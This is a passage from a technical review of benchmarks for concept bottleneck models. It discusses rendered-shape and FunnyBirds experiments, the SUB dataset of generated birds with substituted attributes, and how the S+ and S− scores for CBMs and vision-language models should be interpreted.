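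Robustness to backgrounds doesn't extend to every kind of change either. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared a post-hoc CBM with an ordinary classifier on CUB and RIVAL-10 under geometric and semantic changes to the images. The bottleneck didn't consistently make the model more robust, since it increased sensitivity in some respects and reduced it in others.

### Raising the correlation between two concepts

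Rendering lets an experimenter set a correlation instead of accepting the one in the photographs. Heidemann and colleagues rendered datasets of 10,000 images, each showing a simple three-dimensional scene with two to four shapes. The concepts were six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball with flat faces). Size, material and colour varied at random. The researchers trained only the concept detector, to find out whether it could learn the concepts at all.

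They first varied the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1 and tested every detector on images where the two shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at lower correlations, probably because fewer training images showed one shape without the other.

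At a correlation of 0.89, with half the training data, an ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal the problem. It did show up in accuracy on independent samples, in the share of attribution maps whose peak fell on the shape, and in concept removal accuracy, which is the share of correctly detected shapes that the model stopped reporting after the experimenters rendered the scene without them.

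In a second experiment, Heidemann and colleagues made one pair of shapes always occur together and repeated this for all 15 pairs. They tested on uncorrelated images.

| Shapes that always occurred together | Accuracy, first shape | Accuracy, second shape | Lowest accuracy among other shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 82.3% (sphere) |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% (cylinder) |
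| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 97.6% (cylinder) |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 98.9% (cube) |

With a correlation of 1, both concepts have identical labels on every training image, so training doesn't push the detector to answer differently for them. If it always gives the same answer for both, it is right about exactly one of them whenever a test image shows only one. The two accuracies then add to 100% plus the share of test images that show both shapes or neither. That share is 44.4% if images with two, three and four different shapes are equally common and the shapes are chosen at random. The published accuracies fit this closely, with sums between 142.6% and 146.2% for all 15 pairs.

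The sum is fixed, but how it splits between the two concepts depends on what the detector has learned. In the torus and icosphere experiment, the detector learned to recognize the torus and reported an icosphere whenever it found a torus. A detector that responded to either shape would score about 72% on each concept, as happened with sphere and icosphere. Cone and torus, with their distinctive outlines, usually kept a high accuracy when paired with another shape. So if the training data never separates icospheres from something easier to detect, we can infer little from the label "icosphere" about what the score measures.

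The correlation also hurt detection of shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with toruses, the detector became worse at cylinders, probably because cubes and cylinders normally share features inside the network. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy by 21.1 points in that case but did not solve the problem for cubes.

Giving independent samples more weight in the training loss improved accuracy on the correlated concepts. At a correlation of 0.94, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 80.6% for the icosphere and, in a dataset where the cube was correlated with the cone, from 75.6% to 83.2% for the cube. The method cannot be used at a correlation of 1, because there are no independent samples to weight. It is also untested on data with many correlated pairs, such as CUB, which had 119 pairs with correlations of 0.6 or more.

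Strong correlations between concepts can also make a model look better on intervention tests, which correct its concept predictions. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) varied the correlation in a synthetic dataset and found that interventions became more effective as the correlation rose. A larger gain from corrections can therefore come from concepts that predict one another, so it isn't evidence that the detector can tell them apart.

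### Birds with interchangeable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) brought this control to a dataset more like CUB. Its rendering program starts with a neutral bird body and adds one each from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. The dataset uses 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. It has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

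The program can render the same scene again without the beak, leaving no black patch or blurred edge. Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training images. These two steps avoid the main objection to masking, which is that masked images differ from those the network was trained on. An image without a beak may fit several species, so Hesse and colleagues counted every species with the remaining parts as a correct answer.

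The researchers removed one part at a time to estimate how much each part matters to the model, then compared these estimates with the importance that 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods assigned to each part. They also measured background independence, the share of background objects whose removal lowers the target class's score by less than 5%. None of the combinations used a CBM, but an evaluator could apply both procedures to a CBM's scores for concepts such as "curved beak".

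ProtoPNet classifies an image by how closely its patches resemble patches from training images. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 image patches and found that only 510 overlapped the same part of the bird as the training patch they had been matched to, while 26.3% overlapped no part of the bird. This result is relevant to any model whose explanations refer to named or pictured parts.

Standard FunnyBirds does not break correlations between parts, because every complete bird of a species has the same five parts. The labels are exact but still class-level, so a model could identify the species and look up its parts as well as it could on CUB. Evaluators can find more useful images among the 2,542 part combinations that belong to no species. For example, a bird with the beak of one species and the tail, wings, eyes and feet of others shows whether the beak score depends on the beak.

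Two projects have modified the dataset along these lines, though both studied concept activation vectors, which are directions in an ordinary network that correspond to concepts. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) rendered ten classes that each had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random for each image. It then replaced only the defining part. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gave each type of beak a matching tail in 70% of images and divided the other 30% equally among the remaining tails. A tail detector that used only the beak would be right on 70% of these images but wrong on the mismatched birds, which would reveal its reliance on the beak.

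### A generator built for concept models

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found that 72 of 123 papers on CBMs since 2020 used CUB. As an alternative, they offer two generators, one for pictures of robots and one for Sudoku boards. A user can set the rule that connects concepts to classes, how common each combination of concepts is, how finely the concepts divide the image, how many labels are wrong or missing, and the image resolution. The robot generator can also produce text descriptions or tables.

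The robots belong to two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. The robots vary in nine parts, including the feet (ten shapes) and hands (six shapes), which gives 7,680 robots in 71 colour schemes. In the main experiment, a robot's type depended on several features, including whether its feet were pointy or flat. Only six of the ten foot shapes appeared in training, but the test set contained all ten.

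An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. A CBM whose list included "pointy feet" scored 84.5% without corrections and 92.0% after a user corrected every concept. A second CBM had a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes seen in training, a list an annotator might have made from those images. Correcting every concept raised its accuracy only from 77.6% to 85.7%. For robots with a new foot shape, the correct label for all six foot concepts was "absent", so corrections couldn't indicate whether the feet were pointy. After full correction, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

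Skirzyński and colleagues could trace this failure to the list of concepts, whereas with photographs it would be hard to tell whether the list, the detector or the labels were at fault. They also tested a concept embedding model (CEM). A probe trained on robots with new foot shapes could read "pointy" or "flat" from the CEM's concept vectors with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on the familiar shapes reached only 30% to 90%. So the vectors contained the information, but in a form that a model fitted to the training robots could not use.

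In the same experiments, CLIP, a widely used VLM, supplied the concept labels for training a CBM. Correcting every concept lowered the model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing between two types. As a control, the researchers replaced the concept scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though none of the answers changed, so the correct labels had not caused the drop. They conclude that the model had relied on leakage in the exact values of the scores. Some of the loss could also come from giving the label predictor values unlike those it saw in training.

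Average accuracy can also mislead when someone else supplies the corrections. A simulated expert and a large language model each got about 80% of the concepts right, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model's only 11%. The language model's corrections helped less because its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees. That concept most needed correction, since the detector could do no better than chance on it at the images' low resolution.

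Small detection errors add up on the Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are valid, and the validity of each is a concept. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of boards have at least one error. At a 2.6% error rate, about half do. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell, the share of boards that a CBM could classify by itself with 99% accuracy fell from 79.8% to 58.8%.

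These experiments mostly concern the concept list and the path from concepts to class. They do not test whether the foot score depends on the feet. The generator would allow such a test, since a user can make two parts occur together in training and separately in the test set, as Heidemann and colleagues did with shapes.

### How far results from rendered images carry over

Rendering solves the problems that make CUB hard to interpret. The labels are exact because the program specifies which parts to draw. It can also produce any combination of parts in any quantity, including combinations that don't exist in nature.

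To use rendered scenes, the evaluator usually has to train a new model on them. The result then applies to the design and training method, and only indirectly to the model that someone intends to use. Rendered shapes are also easier to recognise than most bird attributes. Heidemann and colleagues found that problems began at a correlation of about 0.9, but at lower correlations when there was less data, and that they affected the harder of two shapes to recognise. A correlation of 0.7 between subtle plumage features, with about 60 photographs per species, may therefore be too high.

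Some findings from synthetic data have carried over to other settings. When Hesse and colleagues added real background photographs and textured parts, their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. Their result for ProtoPNet agrees with an earlier study in which people judged its explanations. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same loss of accuracy after corrections on two real datasets. They expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it, but warn that their accuracies may be higher than those on real data.

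A failure on rendered images is therefore more informative than a success. If a design confuses two plainly different shapes because they occurred together in training, nothing in the design prevents the same confusion between crowns and wings. A design may pass only because the shapes were easy to tell apart. Rendered images also cannot test a CBM already trained on CUB, because its "blue crown" detector was not trained on cartoon birds. Testing that detector requires photorealistic birds with a single attribute replaced.

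## Generating birds with one attribute replaced

SUB contains 38,400 synthetic photographs of birds. Its name is short for Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), and each photograph shows a CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a Cardinal with a spotted breast. Bader and colleagues built it to test CBMs already trained on CUB. Alshami and colleagues chose it over masking for their own benchmark because masks can introduce artefacts. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) used it in *What You See Is What You Certify* to test models that process each region of a bird separately.

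### Why a prompt is not enough

Bader and colleagues asked FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model from Black Forest Labs, for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, but it generated an ordinary Blue Jay. Prompting did work for some simple changes, such as giving a White Pelican a pink crown.

Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, call this failure default completion bias. When some features nearly always occur together in a generator's training pictures, its output drifts towards that combination even if the prompt is clear. They tested video generators, one of which produced a daytime rainbow when asked for a rainbow at night. When they rewrote the prompts to ask for the common version of each scene, the results closely matched those for the rare version, so the generator had apparently ignored the unusual part of the original prompt. This resembles the fault that SUB is meant to expose in CBMs, since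 in both cases the species determines the crown.

Researchers have tried several ways to generate rare pictures. *SeedSelect*, a method from *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023), searches for a starting point that leads to the rare picture. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) describes R2F, which starts from a common prompt and moves towards the rare one, using the rare prompt itself at every other step. *ADAPT* (2026) argues that this switching gives the generator inconsistent guidance. Bader and colleagues instead generate two pictures side by side and let one influence the other.

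### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. During training, a network sees pictures with noise added and learns to predict that noise. Its loss is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

where ε is the added noise, x_t is the noisy picture at time t, c is the caption and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise and repeats. Latent diffusion models do this on a compressed version of the picture, which saves computation.

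To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the program compares the prediction made with the prompt to one made without it, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + s × [ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)]

The guidance scale s was 3.5 for SUB. Raising it strengthens the prompt's influence, but Kang and Zwicker warn that even strong guidance can fail when the combination is rare.

### Tying two pictures together

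Tied Diffusion Guidance (TDG) adds a second picture, the guide, in which the new attribute is easy to draw. It needs no retraining of the generator. For the Blue Jay, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write two prompts, one for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one for a bird with a yellow crown.
2. Start both pictures from the same random noise.
3. At each step, predict the noise in each picture under its own prompt.
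4. Compare the two predictions element by element, and average them where they differ least.
5. Subtract the resulting noise from each picture, reduce the share of elements to average, and repeat from step 3.
6. Keep the Blue Jay and discard the guide.

An element here is one number in the compressed picture. Let a be the prediction for the picture being updated, b the prediction for the other picture, and η the share of elements to average. The averaging rule is

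μ(a, b, η)ᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 if |aᵢ − bᵢ| is among the smallest share η of the differences

μ(a, b, η)ᵢ = aᵢ otherwise

The Blue Jay picture uses μ(ε̃_jay, ε̃_guide, η), and the guide uses μ(ε̃_guide, ε̃_jay, η). The following example uses invented predictions with only four elements.

| | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Element 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the Blue Jay | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
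| Prediction for the guide | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Both pictures, η = 1 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Blue Jay, η = 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Guide, η = 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The two pictures start from the same noise and receive the same update while η = 1, so they stay identical and follow the average of the two prompts. Both prompts mention a yellow crown but only one mentions a Blue Jay, which probably helps preserve the crown. With η = 0.5, the two elements that differ most keep their own values. The pictures can then separate where the prompts differ, so the jay can develop blue wings while the guide becomes another bird.

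The share η falls over time according to the schedule

η(t) = 1 if t > t_max

η(t) = [(t − t_min)/(t_max − t_min)]ᵏ if t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

η(t) = 0 if t < t_min

where t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. Bader and colleagues used k = 10 and t_min = 0.2 throughout. They set t_max to 0.9 for colours and shapes and to 0.6 for patterns.

| t | η for colours and shapes | η for patterns |
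|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | below 0.0001 | 0.001 |

At t = 0.8, for example, the colour schedule gives (0.6/0.7)¹⁰, or about 0.21. The tenth power makes the tie fade long before t reaches t_min. By t = 0.55, the program averages only about one element in a thousand, so the guide must influence colour mostly near the start. For patterns, the two pictures stay identical for the first 40% of the time range, compared with 10% for colours and shapes.

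Bader and colleagues chose these values by inspecting three to five species with a few attributes of each type, because tuning them over the whole pipeline would have taken too many resources. They then generated 50 images for every combination of species and attribute and checked, for two or three attributes, that at least ten species had five or more usable images. Anyone using a different generator will probably need to repeat this search.

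The evidence that TDG improves on prompting is eight side-by-side examples, without success rates for either method. In some cases, the guide and the target converged to the same picture. A builder could measure the benefit by generating the same combinations with both methods and comparing how many images pass the filter described below.

### Prompts for colours, shapes and patterns

Colours were the easiest attributes to change, and a generic "bird" was enough as the guide. To give a European Goldfinch a black crown, one prompt described a European Goldfinch with black crown feathers, and the other described a bird with the same feathers.

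Changing a shape required a guide species that naturally has the new shape. For a Blue Jay with a needle-shaped bill, the guide prompt described a hummingbird. The main prompt described a Blue Jay with a beak like a hummingbird's and specified the body of a Blue Jay, to keep the rest of the bird from changing.

Patterns were the hardest to change. They too needed a particular guide species, such as the Brown Thrasher for spotted breasts or the Song Sparrow for striped ones, but here the guide prompt also had to name the pattern. Otherwise the guide could lose its spots instead of the Cardinal gaining them.

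The prompts need careful wording. The example prompts for spotted breasts describe a spotted belly, although breast pattern and belly pattern are separate attributes in CUB. The later checks therefore have to test for the intended attribute instead of relying on the prompt.

### Choosing species, attributes and images

TDG often fails, so Bader and colleagues put most of their work into selection. They first looked for species that FLUX generates reliably. They generated 20 images of each of CUB's 200 species and ran them through a bird classifier that was 88% accurate on CUB's test photographs. They kept the 33 species for which it classified every image correctly.

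To choose attributes, they used InternVL-2.5-8B, a VLM that answers questions about images. They asked it a multiple-choice question for each of CUB's 28 attribute groups, such as crown colour, with "other" as an extra option. They tried different confidence thresholds for its answers and kept the 45 attributes it could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.

Combining 33 species with 45 attributes gives 1,485 pairs. This total includes pairs in which the species already has the attribute, although the paper describes excluding them. People removed these pairs at a later stage, but removing them before generation would save computation.

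TDG then produced 500 images per pair, or 742,500 in total, each with a guide that was later discarded. Bader and colleagues used InternVL to answer the same multiple-choice question about every image. They dropped the images for which it did not select the new attribute, ranked the rest by its confidence and kept the top 50. If fewer than 50 images passed, they dropped the whole pair. This filtering removed images in which the new attribute was missing, the wrong part had changed or little had changed, and it left 831 pairs.

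Four volunteers judged 40 randomly chosen images per attribute, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to two questions: whether the image showed the new attribute, and whether the bird still looked like the reference species. Bader and colleagues dropped every attribute with fewer than 90% "yes" answers to the first question. They also removed pairs if the attribute was often wrong, if too much else had changed, or if the species already had the attribute. The final dataset has 32 attributes and 768 pairs with 50 images each, a total of 38,400 images, or about 5% of those generated.

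The volunteers removed only 63 pairs. The 13 attributes that were on the first list but not the last therefore had at most 63 pairs in total when the volunteers began, so the VLM had already done most of the filtering.

The human sample was also small, with 1,280 images for the 32 final attributes. That is fewer than two per pair, which is enough to find bad attributes but not to judge each pair. Even with 40 images per attribute, an attribute that TDG drew correctly in only 85% of images would have about a one-in-four chance of reaching the 90% threshold. Someone building a similar dataset could focus more of the human checking on pairs for which few images passed the VLM filter, since these are most likely to contain mistakes.

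### How accurate the labels are

Seventeen of SUB's 32 attributes are also among the 112 that CBMs for CUB normally use. For these 17, Bader and colleagues report that 98.9% of SUB's labels are correct, compared with 57.5% for CUB. The comparison overstates the difference because the two figures come from different measurements.

For SUB, volunteers saw an image with its intended label and judged whether the label was right, with "somewhat" counting as half. The same answers had already been used to choose which attributes to keep in the dataset, which raises SUB's figure further. For CUB, the researchers took the images whose species label marks an attribute as present, and counted how often the worker who annotated the image had independently reported that attribute. If a worker called a red breast rufous, that would count as an error, whereas a SUB volunteer shown the label "red" might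 well accept it. Body parts hidden in the image also lower CUB's figure. Across all the CUB concepts that CBMs use, Bader and colleagues found that the species labels and the workers' labels agree 82.5% of the time. This is much higher than 57.5%, largely because it includes the many attributes that both mark as absent.

A second human study gives a fairer comparison. Volunteers saw three images from each pair and chose the attribute they saw from all the options in its group, without being told the intended answer. They chose the intended attribute 94.0% of the time, more than 36 points above the CUB figure, so SUB's labels describe its images much better. But part of the advantage comes from selection, because the VLM had already discarded images in which it had trouble identifying the attribute.

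### What the selection favours

Keeping the images with the most confident VLM answers probably favours birds whose new attribute is large, vivid and in full view. A CBM may therefore do better on SUB than it would on real birds with unusual plumage. This makes a failure on SUB more convincing and a success less convincing, since the attribute should have been easy to see. The filter could also give other VLMs an advantage over CBMs, if models trained on similar images and captions do well on the same pictures.

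The filter removed 44% of the pairs, probably not at random. If the generator fails most often on the most unusual combinations, the remaining pairs show birds closer to real ones. The pairs also cover the species unevenly, with an average of 24 of the 33 species for each attribute. Results for each attribute and each species are therefore worth reporting alongside the overall average.

The choice of species may bias results in the other direction. A species that a classifier recognises in every generated image is likely to be distinctive. SUB includes the Cardinal, Mallard, Horned Puffin and Painted Bunting, but none of CUB's gulls or terns, many of which look alike. A detector that infers concepts from the species would recognise distinctive birds especially easily, so SUB may make this shortcut look more common than it is across all 200 species.

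Some images no longer look like their species. Volunteers recognised the reference species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% of the time for only 10. The Western Grebe, Pacific Loon and Green Violetear changed the most when given spotted breasts. Bader and colleagues argue that this matters little as long as the new attribute is visible, because they use many species to show each attribute on varied birds. That is reasonable for testing whether a model detects the new attribute. The change in appearance is a bigger problem for concluding that the model looked up the concepts of a Pacific Loon, since the bird in the image may no longer resemble one.

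Neither filter checked the other attributes individually, so a change of breast colour could have spread to the belly or throat. A builder could reduce this risk by also asking the VLM about the remaining attribute groups and dropping images where those answers don't match the species' usual attributes.

The published attributes cover a narrow range, with 27 colours, four patterns and one shape, the needle-shaped bill. SUB therefore mainly tests whether models detect colours on the right part of a bird. The attributes don't include a yellow crown, so the Blue Jay that opens the paper isn't part of the benchmark. Applying the method to concepts such as bone spurs in X-rays would require a generator that can draw them and experts who can check the results.

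SUB also doesn't show the same bird before and after a change, which is why Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) edited existing images instead in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. It doesn't include generated birds with their usual attributes either. If a CBM misses a grey crown on a SUB image, the cause could be the unfamiliar combination or some difference between generated pictures and real photographs. A builder can help to separate the two by first testing the CBM on images of each species with its normal attributes, made with the same generator, tie and filters.

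## Scoring models on substituted attributes

For a Blue Jay with a grey crown, a bird model's "grey crown" score should be high and its "blue crown" score, which is high for ordinary Blue Jays, should be low. Bader and colleagues measure how well a model meets each requirement separately, as S+ and S−.

### What the two scores measure

S+ = percentage of images in which the model reports the new attribute

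S− = percentage of images in which the model does not report the old attribute

A CBM normally reports a concept when its probability exceeds 0.5. For CBMs, S+ covers only the 17 SUB attributes that are among CUB's usual concepts. S− covers only images of species whose class-level labels include another attribute from the same group, because otherwise there is no old attribute to check.

Both scores test only the concept detector. A model could detect every grey crown and still give crowns no weight in its class prediction, so an evaluator also needs the tests of the label predictor described earlier.

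### The published scores

Bader and colleagues trained CBMs on class-level or image-level labels, either hard or soft. Hard labels mark an attribute as present or absent, while soft labels also reflect how certain the annotators were. Soft labels are training targets, unlike the soft concepts that some CBMs pass to their label predictors. The per-concept CBM trains a separate network for each concept, as Heidemann and colleagues had done with rendered shapes.

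The table below shows the sum of S+ and S−, which the paper reports separately. The last column shows concept accuracy on ordinary CUB test photographs.

| Model | Training labels | S+ | S− | Sum | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Class-level, hard | 40.8 | 51.6 | 92.4 | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level, hard | 34.3 | 54.0 | 88.3 | 96.9% |
| Per-concept CBM | Class-level, hard | 0.39 | 100.0 | 100.4 | 79.4% |
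| CEM | Class-level, hard | 45.7 | 87.2 | 132.9 | 81.3% |
| Independent CBM | Class-level, soft | 12.9 | 94.0 | 106.9 | 85.5% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level, soft | 5.78 | 94.0 | 99.8 | 86.1% |
| Independent CBM | Image-level, hard | 32.8 | 73.6 | 106.4 | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM | Image-level, hard | 27.1 | 67.1 | 94.2 | 86.0% |
| Independent CBM | Image-level, soft | 11.2 | 91.6 | 102.8 | 82.6% |
| Joint CBM | Image-level, soft | 6.06 | 92.4 | 98.5 | 75.8% |
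| People | – | 94.0 | 96.8 | 190.8 | – |

The paper's table lists the scores of 11.2 and 91.6 under image-level soft labels, but its text describes them as results for class-level soft labels. The table above follows the paper's table. Swapping the two independent CBMs with soft labels would change little, since their scores differ by less than three points, but that difference is no basis for choosing between class-level and image-level labels.

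The human scores come from a slightly different task, in which choosing the new attribute ruled out the old one. A CBM scores each concept separately, so it can predict both attributes or neither.

### Why neither score works alone

A detector can get a perfect S− by reporting nothing, or a perfect S+ by reporting everything. The following table shows what simple strategies would score.

| Strategy | S+ | S− | Sum |
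|---|---|---|---|
| Give the species' usual concepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer "absent" every time | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Answer "present" every time | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Answer "present" at random 30% of the time | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Report what is visible | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A detector that answers "present" at the same rate whatever the image shows gets a sum of 100. Subtracting 100 from the sum gives the rate at which a model reports the new attribute minus the rate at which it reports the old one. The independent CBM with class-level hard labels reported the new attribute in 40.8% of images and the old one in 48.4%, a difference of −7.6 points. The CEM reported the new attribute in 45.7% of images and the old one in 12.8%, a difference of +32.9 points.

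Real detectors may mix these strategies. Suppose a detector reports what is visible in a share b of the images and gives the species' usual concepts in a share a. In the rest, it answers "present" at a rate p that doesn't depend on the image. With all quantities written as fractions,

S+ = b + (1 − a − b)p

S− = b + (1 − a − b)(1 − p)

S+ + S− = 1 + b − a

The guessing rate p cancels out, so the sum shows whether grounded answers outnumber lookups, but not how common either is. For the independent CBM, a could be 7.6% with no grounded answers, or 48.4% with grounded answers in 40.8% of images.

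An evaluator can narrow this down by counting how often the model reports only the new attribute, only the old one, both or neither. If the independent CBM's two answers were statistically unrelated, it would report both attributes in about 20% of images and only the old one in about 29%. If it never reported both, it would report only the old one in 48% of images. S+ and S− would be the same in both cases, but the second pattern would be much stronger evidence of lookup.

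The per-concept CBM shows why high values of S− need this scrutiny. It almost never reported a new attribute and never reported an old one, so it probably answered "absent" to nearly everything. Its 79.4% accuracy on CUB supports this. The chance levels that Bader and colleagues calculated for another experiment imply that about 20% of CUB's class-level labels are "present", so a detector that always answered "absent" would be about 80% accurate. The CBM's separate networks had barely learned to report their concepts, so its result isn't a fair test of whether using separate networks helps with grounding.

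The CEM's result is harder to explain. It had by far the best sum on SUB, but its 81.3% accuracy on CUB was barely better than always answering "absent". Saralajew and colleagues' CEM, trained on class-level labels, matched 94.9% of those labels and 81.2% of the workers' answers. Bader and colleagues may therefore have scored their CEM against labels other than those it learned, or the CEM may have trained poorly. Its lead on SUB may also be unreliable, because a CEM scored only 32.6 and 52.3 in Alshami and colleagues' 2026 rerun, a sum of 84.9.

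### What "below chance" means

Bader and colleagues conclude that every CBM they tested detected new attributes less accurately than chance, which they set at 50%. A detector that flipped a fair coin for every concept would score 50% on average. But about four in five CUB labels are "absent", so a detector that guessed "present" at the rate it saw in training would get an S+ of about 20 and an S− of about 80. The CEM scored higher than that detector on both measures. The independent CBM with class-level hard labels scored higher on S+ but much lower on S−.

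The sum doesn't require a choice of guessing rate. Five of the ten trained models had sums below 100, two of them by less than two points. The three clearly below 100 were the independent and joint CBMs with class-level hard labels and the joint CBM with image-level hard labels. These three reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one, which is worse than guessing at any fixed rate. The other seven had sums near or above 100, and the CEM's was well above it.

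These comparisons assume that the model guesses "present" at the same rate for new and old attributes. If the old attributes are more common in training, a detector might answer "present" for them 45% of the time and for the new ones 35% of the time, whatever the image shows. Its sum would be 90 even if it ignored the species. A sum slightly below 100 is therefore weak evidence of lookup, but a sum near 190, like the human score, is hard to explain unless the model uses the image.

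Soft labels show how much the cut-off can affect S+. Switching the independent CBM from hard to soft class-level labels lowered its S+ from 40.8 to 12.9, but raised its sum from 92.4 to 106.9. A soft label can be well below 1 even when an attribute is present, so the trained model may rarely give the attribute a probability above 0.5. For example, the model might give "grey crown" a probability of 0.4 and "blue crown" 0.2 for a jay with a grey crown. It has ranked the two correctly, but a cut-off of 0.5 would mark both as absent, while a cut-off of 0.3 would get both right.

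### Results for vision-language models

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which measure how well an image matches a text. These VLMs don't easily give yes-or-no answers about single attributes, so for each image the researchers counted the attribute in the tested group whose text matched best as present, and all the others as absent. They also included "none" as an option.

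This choice has a different chance level. For a group with n attributes, it is 1/(n + 1), since "none" is also an option. That is 6.25% for crown colour, which has 15 attributes, and 20% for breast pattern, which has four. The average over SUB's images is 9.3%. A random choice avoids the old attribute 90.7% of the time, which is the chance level for S−.

A VLM chooses only once per group, so S+ and S− show roughly how its choices divide. The figures below are approximate because S− leaves out some images.

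| Model | New attribute | Old attribute | Another attribute or "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 39.2% | 26.9% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.5% | 26.8% | 27.7% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2% | 22.5% | 32.3% |
| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7% | 18.3% | 36.0% |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0% | 23.4% | 36.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| People | 92.4% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 9.3% | 9.3% | 81.4% |

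The VLMs detected 39% to 47% of the new attributes, at least four times chance. They also chose the old attribute two to three times as often as expected by chance. Bader and colleagues call this hallucination because the old attribute is no longer in the image.

However, the old attribute may still be partly visible in some images. When people failed to choose the new attribute, they chose the old one about 36% of the time, similar to the VLMs' 34% to 49%. People made far fewer mistakes, so traces of the old attribute can explain only a small part of the VLMs' errors. The old colour may also remain elsewhere on the bird. A Blue Jay with a grey crown still has a lot of blue plumage, and a VLM that matches "blue crown" to any blue bird would choose wrongly even if it had not learned to associate Blue Jays with blue crowns.

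A CEM and a SigLIP model both have an S+ of 45.7, but the two scores are not equivalent. The CEM gave separate yes-or-no answers about the 17 attributes shared with CUB's usual concepts. The SigLIP model chose one option from each group, including attributes outside those 17. To compare the two kinds of model, an evaluator would have to make the CBM choose within each group too, and give both models the same attributes and options.

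### Testing the lookup explanation

Bader and colleagues argue that training on class-level labels, the usual practice, doesn't teach a CBM to recognise a concept in new combinations. Their results support this claim. Alshami and colleagues favour a more specific explanation, that the detector recognises the species and gives its usual concepts, partly because models with a higher S+ often had a lower S−. But we would expect that trade-off from models that answer "present" at different rates, whereas giving a species' usual concepts should lower both scores together.

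The independent CBM with class-level hard labels didn't simply recognise the species and look up its attributes. On CUB, it matched 96.7% of the labels, so it must have predicted at least about 83% of the attributes labelled as present and at most about 4% of those labelled as absent. A lookup model that recognised the species equally reliably on SUB would have stayed close to these rates. Instead, the CBM predicted the old attribute in only 48.4% of SUB images and the new one in 40.8%. The CUB figures are averages over all 112 concepts, but their differences from the SUB rates are large.

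This change could be a response to the new attribute, or the generated images could have disrupted the detector's scores in general. Checking a third attribute from the same group would help to distinguish the two. For a Blue Jay with a grey crown, the evaluator could check "red crown", which is neither the old colour nor the new one. If the model predicted red crowns in 40% of such images, an S+ of 40.8 would not be evidence that it detects grey ones. If it predicted them in 4%, most of its correct predictions of grey would depend on something in the image.

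The model may be responding to something other than the crown. A grey crown may make the bird look like a different species, and a lookup detector would then give that species' concepts, including "grey crown". This risk is greater for patterns, because the picture that guided the generator showed a species that naturally has the pattern. For example, a Cardinal given a spotted breast, guided by a picture of a Brown Thrasher, might receive the whole list of thrasher concepts. S+ would count the spotted breast as a success whether the model detected the spots or looked up the species. The evaluator can detect a lookup by checking whether the scores for wings, bill and tail also moved towards the thrasher's values.

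Training labels affect the result. With image-level hard labels, the independent CBM's sum rose from 92.4 to 106.4, and the joint CBM's rose from 88.3 to 94.2. S+ fell in both models, so S+ alone would have suggested that they got worse. Image-level labels allow a detector to give different answers for birds of the same species, so the lookup explanation predicts some improvement. But both models remained far below the human sum of 190.8, so class-level labels cannot be the only problem. VLMs also favoured the old attribute among their wrong answers, although they hadn't trained on CUB's class-level labels.

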